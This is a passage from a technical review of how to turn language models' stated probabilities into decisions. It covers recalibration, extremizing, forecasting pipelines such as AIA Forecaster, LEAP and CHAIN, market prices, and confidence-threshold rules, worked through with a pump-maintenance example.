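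A registered experiment tested four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, on problems with exact answers. Some problems involved updating a probability on new evidence. Others involved combining the rates of two groups, with the rates described as either successes or failures. The figures are average errors in percentage points, except in the last column, which gives the difference between the answers under the two descriptions.

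| Request | Updating problems | Combining problems | Difference between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights made all three measures worse, by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang replaced the weighted mean of the same estimates with a plain mean, no measure changed by more than 0.07 points, so the results got worse because the models wrote worse estimates when asked for weights. Working through the calculation first gave better results than every form of averaging, though a forecast about a real pump seldom comes with all the numbers that such a calculation needs.

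Jhang tested anchoring by having models estimate quantities after seeing a random number, and calculated an index like Huang and colleagues', but on a logarithmic scale. Asking for five estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. The random number had little effect on single estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. That is encouraging about newer models, but the questions had factual answers, which the models may have recalled instead of relying on the anchor.

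In another registered experiment, changing the response scale had a clearer effect. Average errors were 6.8 to 11.5 points larger on scales from 0 to 13 and from 0 to 15 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The models copied numbers from the prompt less often on the short scales, but some of those numbers were too large for those scales. A developer who judged the scales by how often the models copied would have chosen a less accurate one.

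Jhang also compared ways to ask models about three mutually exclusive outcomes. Telling the models to make their answers add up to 100% gave an average error of 8.67 points. Dropping that instruction and normalizing the answers in code reduced the error to 7.40. Asking about each outcome in a separate call reduced it to 6.96, but this further improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It therefore seems better to normalize the answers in code than to ask the models to do it.

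### Recalibration

A consistent error survives any amount of averaging, but past outcomes can reveal it. The standard correction is Platt scaling, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies to the log-odds of a forecast:

corrected log-odds = a × (stated log-odds) + b

The code fits the slope a and intercept b by minimizing log loss on resolved questions. The intercept moves every probability in the same direction, while the slope moves them toward 50% or away from it. With a = 1 and b = −1, a stated 15% becomes 6% and a stated 60% becomes 36%. With a = 1.73 and b = 0, they become 5% and 67%. Either correction would stop the scaffold from buying the precaution at a stated 15%, but the first lowers the pump's 60% and the second raises it. Choosing between them requires resolved questions with stated probabilities from across the scale.

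Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature τ. For a yes-or-no question, it is Platt scaling with a = 1/τ and b = 0. Programmers normally apply temperature scaling to the raw scores (logits) that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. A stated probability has already been converted. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens if the code converts it again. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Given 0.99 and 0.01 as scores, it returns 73% and 27%, and at τ = 1 no stated probability can come out more extreme than that.

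On a set of film reviews, the fitting procedure then chose a temperature of 0.31, which is the correction for an underconfident model, although the stated probabilities were overconfident. The remedy is to take the logarithm of each stated probability first, divide by τ, and only then apply softmax. With τ = 2, 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. (A stated 0% has no logarithm, so the code must replace it with some small number.)

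With this inversion, Wang and colleagues found that one model could need opposite corrections for different tasks. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the best temperature was 0.64 for judging whether film reviews were positive, which makes probabilities more extreme, and 1.67 for sorting spoken commands into 60 types, which makes them less extreme. The corrections lowered the ECE from 5.2 to 1.0 points on the reviews and from 11.1 to 7.8 on the commands. They fitted the temperatures to about 5,000 labeled reviews and 2,000 labeled commands. Labeled examples are easy to collect for film reviews but very hard to collect for rare failures.

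### Extremizing

A slope above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. The argument for extremizing is that people who pool their estimates often have different evidence. Suppose a pump starts with even odds of failing, and two inspectors each find a separate fault that triples the odds, so each estimates a 75% chance of failure. Someone who knew about both faults would multiply the odds by nine and estimate 90%, but the mean of the two estimates is 75%. Doubling the average log-odds gives the correct 90%.

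If both inspectors found the same fault, 75% is already correct and doubling the log-odds is a mistake. Repeated runs of one model on the same documents are closer to this case, so extremizing their average needs a different justification, such as evidence that the model's answers stay too close to 50%.

*AIA Forecaster* found such evidence in its own forecasts. Applying a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022, improved the Brier score of the ten-run mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A slope fitted to other questions in the same set did only slightly better, at 0.1071. A slope fitted to an older set of questions scored 0.1104, which was worse than the fixed slope but better than no correction.

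But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same slope worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and raised the squared inconsistency between events and their negations by 61%. If the two probabilities add up to 100%, extremizing keeps them that way, but if they don't, it can widen the gap. For example, 30% and 60% become about 19% and 67%, so the shortfall grows from 10 points to 14.

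A slope of √3 matters a great deal to the pump owner because it turns 22% into 10%, so the scaffold stops protecting every pump with a stated risk between 10% and 22%. In *AIA Forecaster*, the largest improvements came from forecasts of 60% to 80%, followed by those of 20% to 40%. The better average score is therefore weak evidence that the correction helps with a pump at 12%.

### When the questions change

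*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction depend on the question. Its Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a separate language model with a billion parameters that takes the question and another model's stated probability, and outputs a distribution over possible values of the true probability. In the simplest version, this is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and its mean, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast. The version tested in the paper uses a mixture of five Beta distributions.

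The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the distribution should be. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so they fit a single yes-or-no outcome equally well, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on the prediction market Polymarket.

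An expected-utility calculation uses only the mean of the calibrator's distribution, but the width could help in choosing among many options. Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse depends on how noisy each estimate is, and estimates with wider distributions tended to have larger forecasting errors.

Dai and colleagues tested the corrections on 1,614 later questions from the same two platforms, and then on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. These are the results for forecasts by Qwen3-32B:

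| Forecast | Brier score, same platforms | ECE, same platforms | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Mean of ten | 0.143 | 0.097 | not reported | not reported |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

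Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, instead of a fixed formula. On the familiar platforms, averaging ten answers improved the Brier score almost as much as Platt scaling but left most of the calibration error, as we would expect if all ten share that error. On Kalshi, Platt scaling and isotonic regression were both worse than no correction, while the calibrator still helped.

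A difference in how often events happen could cause this. Suppose a developer fits the intercept of −1 at a well-maintained site, where pumps with a stated risk of 15% fail 6% of the time, and then uses it at a site where 15% is correct. The scaffold converts 15% to 6%, leaves those pumps unprotected, and loses 5 on each. The Platt result may also reflect an unusual formula, since Dai and colleagues describe multiplying the slope by the stated probability instead of by its log-odds. The formula can't explain why isotonic regression also failed.

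The calibrator has an advantage, but it also uses more data. Dai and colleagues trained it on 7,824 resolved questions with human forecasts and used another 1,917 to select the best versions. Platt scaling used only the 1,917, and a fixed slope needs none. The researchers used the data they had, so these amounts are not minimums. As a rough guide for a single threshold, 140 resolved cases with a true rate of 6% are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of 2 points, barely enough to distinguish it from 10%.

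*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* fits a shared correction, with one slope and one intercept, to all of ForecastBench and adds a small offset for each of the nine question sources. A penalty on large offsets keeps the correction for a source with few outcomes close to the shared one.

The paper also notes a flaw in how it tested its corrections on past forecasts. It corrected each forecast with a function fitted to all the others, which could include earlier or later forecasts of the same event, so the results may look better than they would on new questions. A developer can avoid this by setting aside whole questions for testing, preferably the most recent ones. Lu's experiment with scripts suggests that the correction also needs refitting when the prompt changes.

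## Forecasting pipelines that search, decompose and combine evidence

A forecasting pipeline changes how the probability is produced. It may have the model search for evidence or judge each piece of evidence separately, or it may use code to combine the evidence. Averaging and recalibration only adjust probabilities that a model has already stated, so they can't supply a fact the model never had, such as the result of last week's pump inspection.

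### The AIA Forecaster, step by step

*AIA Forecaster*, by Alur, Stadie and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a complete forecasting pipeline for yes-or-no questions. Ten agents (copies of a language model with a search tool) research the question independently. Each agent chooses its own search terms, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and states a probability.

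A supervisor language model reads the ten lines of reasoning and looks for disagreements, such as two different base rates. It runs more searches to settle them, produces a new probability, and rates its confidence in the change. If its confidence is high, the code uses the supervisor's probability. Otherwise, the code uses the mean of the ten original probabilities. Finally, the code pushes the result away from 50% with the fixed slope of √3.

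Halawi, Zhang and colleagues described an earlier pipeline in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). In a search step like theirs, the model writes a few queries in advance and can't follow up on what it finds. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Halawi and colleagues showed that systems with search could approach the accuracy of a human crowd.

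On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median superforecaster and 0.1221 for OpenAI's o3 model. The difference from the superforecasters is small enough to be chance (p = 0.15). Alur and colleagues also measured how much each step contributes on these questions:

| Change to the pipeline | Brier score before | Brier score after |
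|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search instead of none | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten runs instead of one run | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor instead of the mean | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Fixed slope applied to the mean | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Search helps most and the supervisor least. The supervisor's gain of 0.0015 is smaller than the difference between the two scores the paper gives for a single run, 0.1182 and 0.1199. The corrected mean also has the same score as the complete system, so these results don't show that the supervisor still helps after the correction.

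A supervisor that can't search does worse than the mean of the individual forecasts. When a model read the ten forecasts and merged them, as in Halawi and colleagues' pipeline, it scored 0.1168 because it gave outliers too much weight. A developer who can't run the extra searches is better off taking the mean.

Search quality also matters. With a weaker search service and queries fixed in advance, the score was 0.1217, barely better than with no search. This may explain why some earlier researchers found that search didn't help.

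One published answer shows why the final correction is risky for rare events. The model forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. It estimated the chance of the record falling at about 0.13% a week, or roughly 0.6% over the month. It then allowed for an upcoming major meet and other unknowns and stated a 97% chance that he would keep the record, which leaves a 3% risk. The correction's slope of √3 turns that 3% into 0.24%. If 0.6% was right, the correction replaced a risk estimate that was five times too high with one that was less than half the right size.

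### Testing a system that searches

A pipeline with a search tool is hard to test on past events because the search can return information from after the forecast date. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information about a stock up to July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. In a pessimistic check, they replaced the forecast with 50% for every question that had at least five suspect results, and the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

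Leaks had a much larger effect on the results of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which appeared to beat all the others on questions from heavily traded markets. The researchers then found that about 17% of its news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. A developer who chooses the model with the best backtest could therefore choose the one that is best at exploiting leaks.

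Live questions avoid this problem. In August 2025, the researchers ran the system on 1,750 questions from open markets without showing it the prices. By August 26, 64 of these markets had closed. The system's Brier score on them was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, while the market's was 0.1111. Without search, the system did worse than stating 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. But these markets all closed within 11 days of the start of the test, so recent news probably mattered more than it would for an event a year away. The sample was also too small to show whether the system or the market was better.

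For the markets that were still open, the mean squared difference between the system's probability and the market price was 0.0522, a typical gap of about 23 percentage points. Even a pipeline that matches the market's average accuracy may therefore lead to a different decision than the market price would in many individual cases.

### LEAP: separate judgments combined by code

When a model reads all the evidence at once, its output doesn't reliably show how much each piece affected its answer. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the evidence fixed and change only how the system turns it into a probability.

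The system starts with a prior, which is the probability before any evidence. If there is a good numerical record, code calculates the prior from it. Otherwise, the model usually estimates it without seeing the evidence. The model then looks at each piece of evidence in a separate call and says how strongly it supports or opposes each outcome. Code converts these labels into likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Bayes' rule combines them:

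odds after = odds before × ratio for item 1 × ratio for item 2

When each outcome can be true or false independently, strong support counts as 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and strong opposition as the inverse. (The code also weakens a ratio when repeated judgments of the same item disagree.)

Suppose a pump has a 6% prior probability of failure, or odds of 6/94 (0.064). A technician reports unusual vibration, and a laboratory finds metal particles in the oil. The model labels each finding as strong support for failure.

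| Evidence included | Odds of failure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 6% |
| Vibration | 0.36 | 27% |
| Vibration and metal particles | 2.05 | 67% |

The code always does this arithmetic correctly, whereas the models that Imran and colleagues tested changed their probabilities too little. The user can also audit the forecast by removing one report and recalculating. Without the laboratory report the probability is 27%, so that report contributed 40 points. The vibration report also contributed 40 points by this measure. Together, though, the two raised the probability by only 61 points, so individual contributions can't be added up.

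The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent once we know whether the pump will fail. If the laboratory just repeated the technician's remark, the second report adds no information and the correct probability is 27%. If a precaution costs 50, the scaffold should buy it only when the probability of failure is above 50%. Counting the same evidence twice pushes the estimate over that threshold, so the scaffold buys the precaution at a regret of 23.

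To prevent this, the model names the source behind each item, and the code keeps one item per source. But each call runs without access to the others' answers, so two calls may name the same source differently, and the code matches names only if they contain the same main words. Evidence from different sources can also overlap. A worn bearing could cause both the vibration and the metal particles, and once the vibration has revealed the worn bearing, the particles add little information about the risk.

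The scaffold's fixed likelihood ratios are another weakness. One strong item of evidence raises the estimated risk from 2% to 10.4%, enough for the scaffold to buy the original precaution. But if that item is vibration that is only twice as common before a failure as otherwise, the risk is about 4%.

Chen and colleagues tested LEAP on 347 tasks with five models. Compared with putting all the evidence in one prompt, it clearly improved the Brier score for three models and made almost no difference for the other two. Only 157 of the tasks were forecasting questions. The others came from tests of web research and already had answers, so the results partly measure confidence in facts. The researchers examined 60 of the tasks more closely, using GPT-5.4-mini:

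| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| One prompt with a prior, mean of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without repeated judgments | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

Averaging two answers used about as many tokens as LEAP, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The prior matters most, and without it LEAP does worse than a single prompt. The pump example shows why, since the same two reports would give a 97% risk of failure if the prior were even odds instead of 6%.

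### CHAIN: direct causes and background

LEAP rates how strongly each item bears on the outcome, but it doesn't trace how one event leads to another. In *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts causal links, such as "a drought causes a crop failure", from dated articles. Code then joins the links into a network and counts the steps between each item and the event being forecast.

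Direct causes keep their weight as they age, while background fades. The main part of an item's weight is

(age in days)^(−ρ/2)

where ρ runs from 0 for a direct cause to 1 for distant background. An item that is 100 days old has a weight of 1 if ρ is 0, 0.32 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.1 if ρ is 1.

The code then looks for chains of links that lead to the event. It drops any chain that shares too many links with a stronger chain pointing the same way, and combines the strengths of the remaining chains on each side as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two chains of strength 0.4 come to 0.64, but if one repeats the other, the total stays at 0.4. The code turns the chains into a probability and averages it with the model's own stated probability, giving the chains more weight if they are numerous, strong and balanced between the two sides.

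The formula for the chains starts from 50% instead of the base rate, so evidence against an unlikely event can raise its estimated probability. Suppose the model states a 6% risk that a pump will fail, and the only chain is weak evidence against failure, with a strength of 0.1. The formula converts this chain into a 45% risk. If the chain gets a tenth of the weight, the final risk is 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 6% = 9.9%, almost at the owner's threshold.

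CHAIN still did well on average. On four sets of forecasting questions, it lowered DeepSeek-V3's average Brier score from 0.244 to 0.179. On four further sets meant to test whether the method generalizes, GPT-4o mini improved from 0.265 to 0.224 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.242 to 0.217. Temperature scaling alone lowered Gemini's score to 0.226. On one of the further sets, Nel's questions from Kalshi, CHAIN scored between 0.230 and 0.234 with these models, hardly better than the 0.24 that stating 40% every time would score.

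Removing the weighting by causal distance worsened DeepSeek-V3's score on the original four sets from 0.179 to 0.199. The score was 0.192 without the step that drops and combines chains, and 0.183 with a fixed mixing weight. Together, these losses equal little more than half of the improvement over asking the model directly. Much of the rest may come from the prompt, which gives the model the organized evidence and the outcomes of earlier events. The accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/128, so each set probably had 128 questions, and some of the differences in accuracy are only one or two answers.

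### Supplying a market price

A pipeline can also include a market's probability in the evidence. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Future Language*, using 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 made each forecast using information from at least seven days before the call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
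| Model with the question only | 0.2635 |
| Model with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.1991 |
| Model with these texts and the price | 0.1674 |
| The same, with an instruction to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Seeing the market price made the model's forecasts much more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the price alone. Instructing the model to update from the price closed most, but not all, of that gap. It also made the forecasts better calibrated than the market, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.051 against 0.065.

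The mixture beat the price by only 0.001. The contracts came from just 70 earnings calls, so many of their outcomes were probably related, and such a small gain could easily be chance. (One of the authors works for Kalshi.)

In 70 cases, the price and the updated forecast were on opposite sides of 50%. The price was on the right side in 42 and the model in 28, so a scaffold with a threshold of 50% would have done better by using the price. The model was right in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model helps when the market is uncertain, but random guessing would get at least 22 right about one time in five.

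The AIA Forecaster gained more on 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets. Without search, giving it the market price improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103, but the price alone scored 0.096. With search, the system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it. A system that is given a price therefore has to be compared with that price, because it adds something only if it finds information traders have missed or weighs the evidence better than they do.

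### The cost of many probabilities

A decision can need dozens of probabilities. DeLLMa's farming example has 16 factors with three values each, so it needs 48 probabilities, one for each value. The AIA Forecaster answers only yes-or-no questions, so it would have to treat each value as a separate question. At 10 research runs and one supervisor per question, that makes 480 runs and 48 supervisors. Halving the runs to five per question would lose little accuracy, since most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first five. But separate forecasts for the three values of a factor might not add up to 100%.

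LEAP can produce one distribution over all three values, so it needs only 16 forecasts. In Chen and colleagues' test of token use, each forecast used about 11,500 tokens after the evidence had been collected, twice as many as a single prompt. The actual number may be higher, because their main setup allows up to 60 calls per forecast. Spread over 60 calls, 11,500 tokens would leave fewer than 200 per call, hardly enough for a question, a passage and an answer. CHAIN needs a network of causal links before it can forecast, but related questions could share one.

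A scaffold can save money by first getting an inexpensive estimate of each probability, then running the full pipeline only where the estimate is close to a decision threshold. If the threshold is 10%, more research on a pump with a stated risk of 60% is unlikely to move the estimate below it. However, the scaffold then relies on the inexpensive estimates that are far from the threshold, and some of those will be badly wrong.

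Little evidence shows that the gains hold on live questions. The live test of the AIA Forecaster supports using search but didn't measure the effects of averaging, the supervisor or the correction separately. The gains reported for LEAP and CHAIN were measured on past questions.

### Private and conditional questions

News searches and market prices contain little information about a particular company's pumps. Search is the AIA Forecaster's most valuable step, so its benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well it would answer questions about those pumps. LEAP is easier to adapt because it can use any collection of texts, including maintenance logs, and its prior could come from the company's own failure records.

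Many decisions also depend on conditional probabilities. If replacing a seal makes a pump less likely to fail, the scaffold needs two probabilities of failure, one if the owner replaces the seal and one if the owner doesn't. If the replacement costs 10 and a failure costs 100, replacing the seal is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 10 percentage points. An error shared by both estimates cancels in the difference, but if the errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of five points, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about seven.

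Alur and colleagues tested only unconditional events and say that conditional forecasts would need significant additional work. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) offers some indirect evidence about them. The researchers tested whether models' conditional probabilities were consistent with their other probabilities. For example, the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both. Forecasters that did better on this test also tended to have better Brier scores. The researchers attribute part of the correlation to stronger models doing better on both measures, and they tested only a few models, all from 2024 or earlier. The test measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so it can't show whether the model is right about what replacing a seal would do.

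Conditional forecasts are hard to score directly because only one of the two conditions comes true for each pump. If the owner replaces the seals on the pumps that look worst, those pumps may fail more often than the others even though the new seals help. An owner with 100 similar pumps could replace the seals on 50 chosen at random and compare each group's failure rate with the model's average forecast for it. This would show whether the model correctly predicts the average effect of a new seal, but not whether it can tell which pumps would benefit most.

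## Experiments in which code makes the choice

To test whether better forecasts lead to better actions, some researchers have code apply a fixed rule to a model's stated probabilities, and they score the action the rule selects. They usually compare it with the action the model picks when asked outright.

### DeLLMa's fruits and stocks

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farming problems and 120 stock problems. In each one, the system had to choose the most profitable of two to seven fruits, or the stock that would gain the most in December 2023. DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose the best fruit in 73.3% of the problems and the best stock in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that had to choose directly, scored 33.3% and 35.0%, barely above the roughly 30% expected from random guessing.

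However, the 120 farming problems are every set of two or more fruits that can be drawn from the same seven, all in the same year. The most profitable of the seven is the right answer in 63 problems, so a system that picks it whenever it is an option scores at least 52.5%, however it arrives at that choice. The stock problems have the same structure, with seven stocks and a single month. The results are therefore weak evidence of how DeLLMa would do in other years.

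To find out how much the stated probabilities contributed, Liu and colleagues replaced them with a uniform distribution, which makes all the listed values of a factor equally likely. They sampled 16 states per action in this test, compared with 64 for the 73.3% result.

| Probabilities of the states | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
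| Uniform | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each got only two fewer problems right without their stated probabilities. Claude 3 got ten fewer, which left it close to random guessing.

The small drop for GPT-4 makes sense if its probabilities contained little information. Liu and colleagues also scored the forecasts against values they had looked up by hand. GPT-4's average log loss was 1.11, Gemini's was 1.09 and Claude's was 1.20. A uniform distribution over three values has a log loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, so if every factor had three values, as in the farming example, none of the models clearly beat it. A uniform forecast would also have an ECE of zero if one of the three values always came true, so GPT-4's low ECE of 0.062 does not show that its probabilities were informative.

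This doesn't explain why Claude 3 lost the most, since its forecasts were the worst. But with only seven fruits, one changed preference can affect many problems. For example, 32 of the 120 problems include the two most profitable fruits, so reversing their order could change 32 answers.

Most of DeLLMa's advantage with GPT-4 therefore seems to come from making the model compare specific outcomes. Even with uniform probabilities, the model chose which values each factor could take and had current prices and yields when it ranked the outcomes. Sampling more outcomes appears to have helped far more than the probabilities did, since GPT-4's score rose from 60.0% with 16 states per action to 73.3% with 64.

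Probabilities can still matter in other decisions. A uniform distribution gives every pump a 50% risk of failure, so the scaffold would protect all of them. The ablation also compared the uniform distribution with DeLLMa's coarse scale, which can't express a small risk.

In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same problems with GPT-4o and got a very different result. Two versions of DeLLMa scored 27.5% and 44.2% on farming, while GPT-4o scored 50.8% when it chose directly. The researchers were proposing a rival method and don't explain why DeLLMa scored so much lower than it had with GPT-4. Their method has the model list and weight the attributes of each option, then adds up the scores. It reached 76.7% on farming without weighting states by their probabilities, which is further evidence that structure can help by itself.

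Luck may have played a large part in the stock results. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, chose the best stock 60.0% of the time when asked directly, compared with 26.7% for GPT-4o. A model that usually picked the same one of the seven stocks could score this high without any forecasting skill if that stock happened to do well.

DeLLMa also has trouble with decisions that involve several steps. *PlanU* (2025) reports a test of DeLLMa, using Mistral-7B, on block-stacking tasks in which moves have uncertain results. DeLLMa did better than two prompting methods on two-step tasks, but its performance fell sharply as the number of steps grew. Its designers did not intend it for such tasks, and the test treated each whole plan as a single decision.

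### Penalties for wrong answers

A cleaner comparison keeps the model's answers and stated confidence the same and changes only who decides whether to use them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned 0, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. Giving a wrong answer loses λ points and withholding a correct one forgoes 1, so the decision threshold is a confidence of λ/(1 + λ). This is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for 10, and 99% for 100. The pump owner's costs of 10 and 90 are equivalent to a penalty of 9, so the owner should trust a forecast that the pump won't fail only if its confidence is at least 90%.

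The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a correct one. Instructing them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Their stated confidence didn't change much with the penalty either, which is what a scaffold needs, because the code accounts for the penalty separately. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the threshold rule afterwards to the confidence that each model had already stated. They report utility divided by 1 + λ, which makes different penalties comparable. On this scale, answering every question earns the model's accuracy minus the threshold, and never answering earns 0. These are the averages for penalties of 10 or more on *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

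| Model | HLE, model's choice | HLE, rule | GPQA, model's choice | GPQA, rule | GSM8K, model's choice | GSM8K, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

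On HLE, the rule raised all ten models' utility, by 0.31 to 0.69. But none reached zero, so a program that rejected every answer regardless of confidence would have done better. On GPQA, the best result with the rule was 0.007, barely better than never answering. Most of the rule's benefit at high penalties came from preventing answers, and it seldom selected a set of answers worth giving.

How far a model's score fell below zero depended mostly on how high its stated confidence was. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on HLE averaged about 51%, far below the 91% threshold, so the rule rejected nearly all of its answers. Qwen3-Next's averaged about 94%, but it got roughly one question in eight right. The rule accepted many of its wrong answers, and it lost at least 10 points for each.

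On GSM8K, almost every answer was right, so there was little to gain from the rule. It made GPT-5-nano's results slightly worse by rejecting many correct answers, because the model was underconfident. Its stated probability averaged 81%, but it was right about 97% of the time.

These results are compatible with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will later give its answer or abstain. A model that answered whenever its confidence exceeded a fixed cutoff, regardless of the size of the penalty, would produce both results.

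*UtilityBench* (2026) also supports using the model's stated confidence instead of its own decision. In every comparison on a set of 3,000 samples, stated confidence ranked responses by utility better than the model's choice to answer or refuse did. A yes-or-no choice doesn't distinguish a 60% answer from a 95% one, so it leaves out information that the code could use.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

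A developer who doesn't know the penalty in advance can average over all possible penalties, as *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) does with its Behavioral Alignment Score. In its setup, a user accepts an answer if the stated confidence s is at least a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), and abstaining scores 0. This is the earlier penalty game with λ = t/(1 − t).

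Suppose every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A correct answer then earns s on average, because the user accepts it at every threshold up to s. A wrong answer earns

−∫ t/(1 − t) dt, taken from 0 to s, = s + ln(1 − s)

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | −5.91 |

Raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 to the score if the answer is right and subtracts more than 2 if it is wrong. Overconfidence lowers the score more than underconfidence because it makes the user accept wrong answers at thresholds where the penalty is very large, while underconfidence makes the user miss a reward of at most 1. If the true probability is 90%, stating 99% lowers the expected score by 0.140, and stating 81% lowers it by 0.026.

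The score is still highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A wrong answer with a confidence of 100% would score minus infinity, so the code has to cap the confidence below 100%. The choice of cap can greatly affect the result. A wrong answer at the cap lowers the score by 5.9 if the cap is 99.9% and by 10.5 if it is 99.999%.

Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes without limit, but it penalizes correct answers given near-zero confidence just as heavily. The two measures were highly correlated in Wu and colleagues' tests because the models were rarely underconfident.

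They tested 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On the medical exam questions of MedQA, all of them had positive scores, from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all 12 had negative scores, so their users would have done better by rejecting every answer. Five of the SimpleQA results were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | −0.48 |
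| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.585 | −0.66 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 0.826 | −1.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | −3.86 |

The new score ranks the models in mostly the same order as ECE does. The clearest exception is Llama 3.3, which is seventh of the 12 by ECE but tenth by the new score. It has a lower ECE than Mistral Small and is right more often, but more of its wrong answers come with a confidence close to 100%. A user who sets a very high threshold to stay safe would still accept those wrong answers.

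*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies the score to agents carrying out longer tasks and reports large negative values for stated confidence. The agents were nearly certain of success on tasks they failed.

A prompt that asked Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with a probability for each, with the code using the most probable one, raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibration with isotonic regression raised it to 0.024. But Llama would have scored about 0.020 if it had stated its overall accuracy of 19.4% for every answer. Recalibration therefore eliminated the negative score, though the probabilities still distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

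### Probabilities that set the size of a bet

Many decisions require choosing an amount rather than yes or no. Prediction markets are convenient for studying these decisions because every bet has a price and a payout. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) used 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 models to compare ways of sizing bets. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, a prediction market.

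Their main rule makes the number of contracts proportional to the gap between the stated probability q and the market price m. If the true probability is p, buying 2(q − m) contracts has an expected profit, before fees, of

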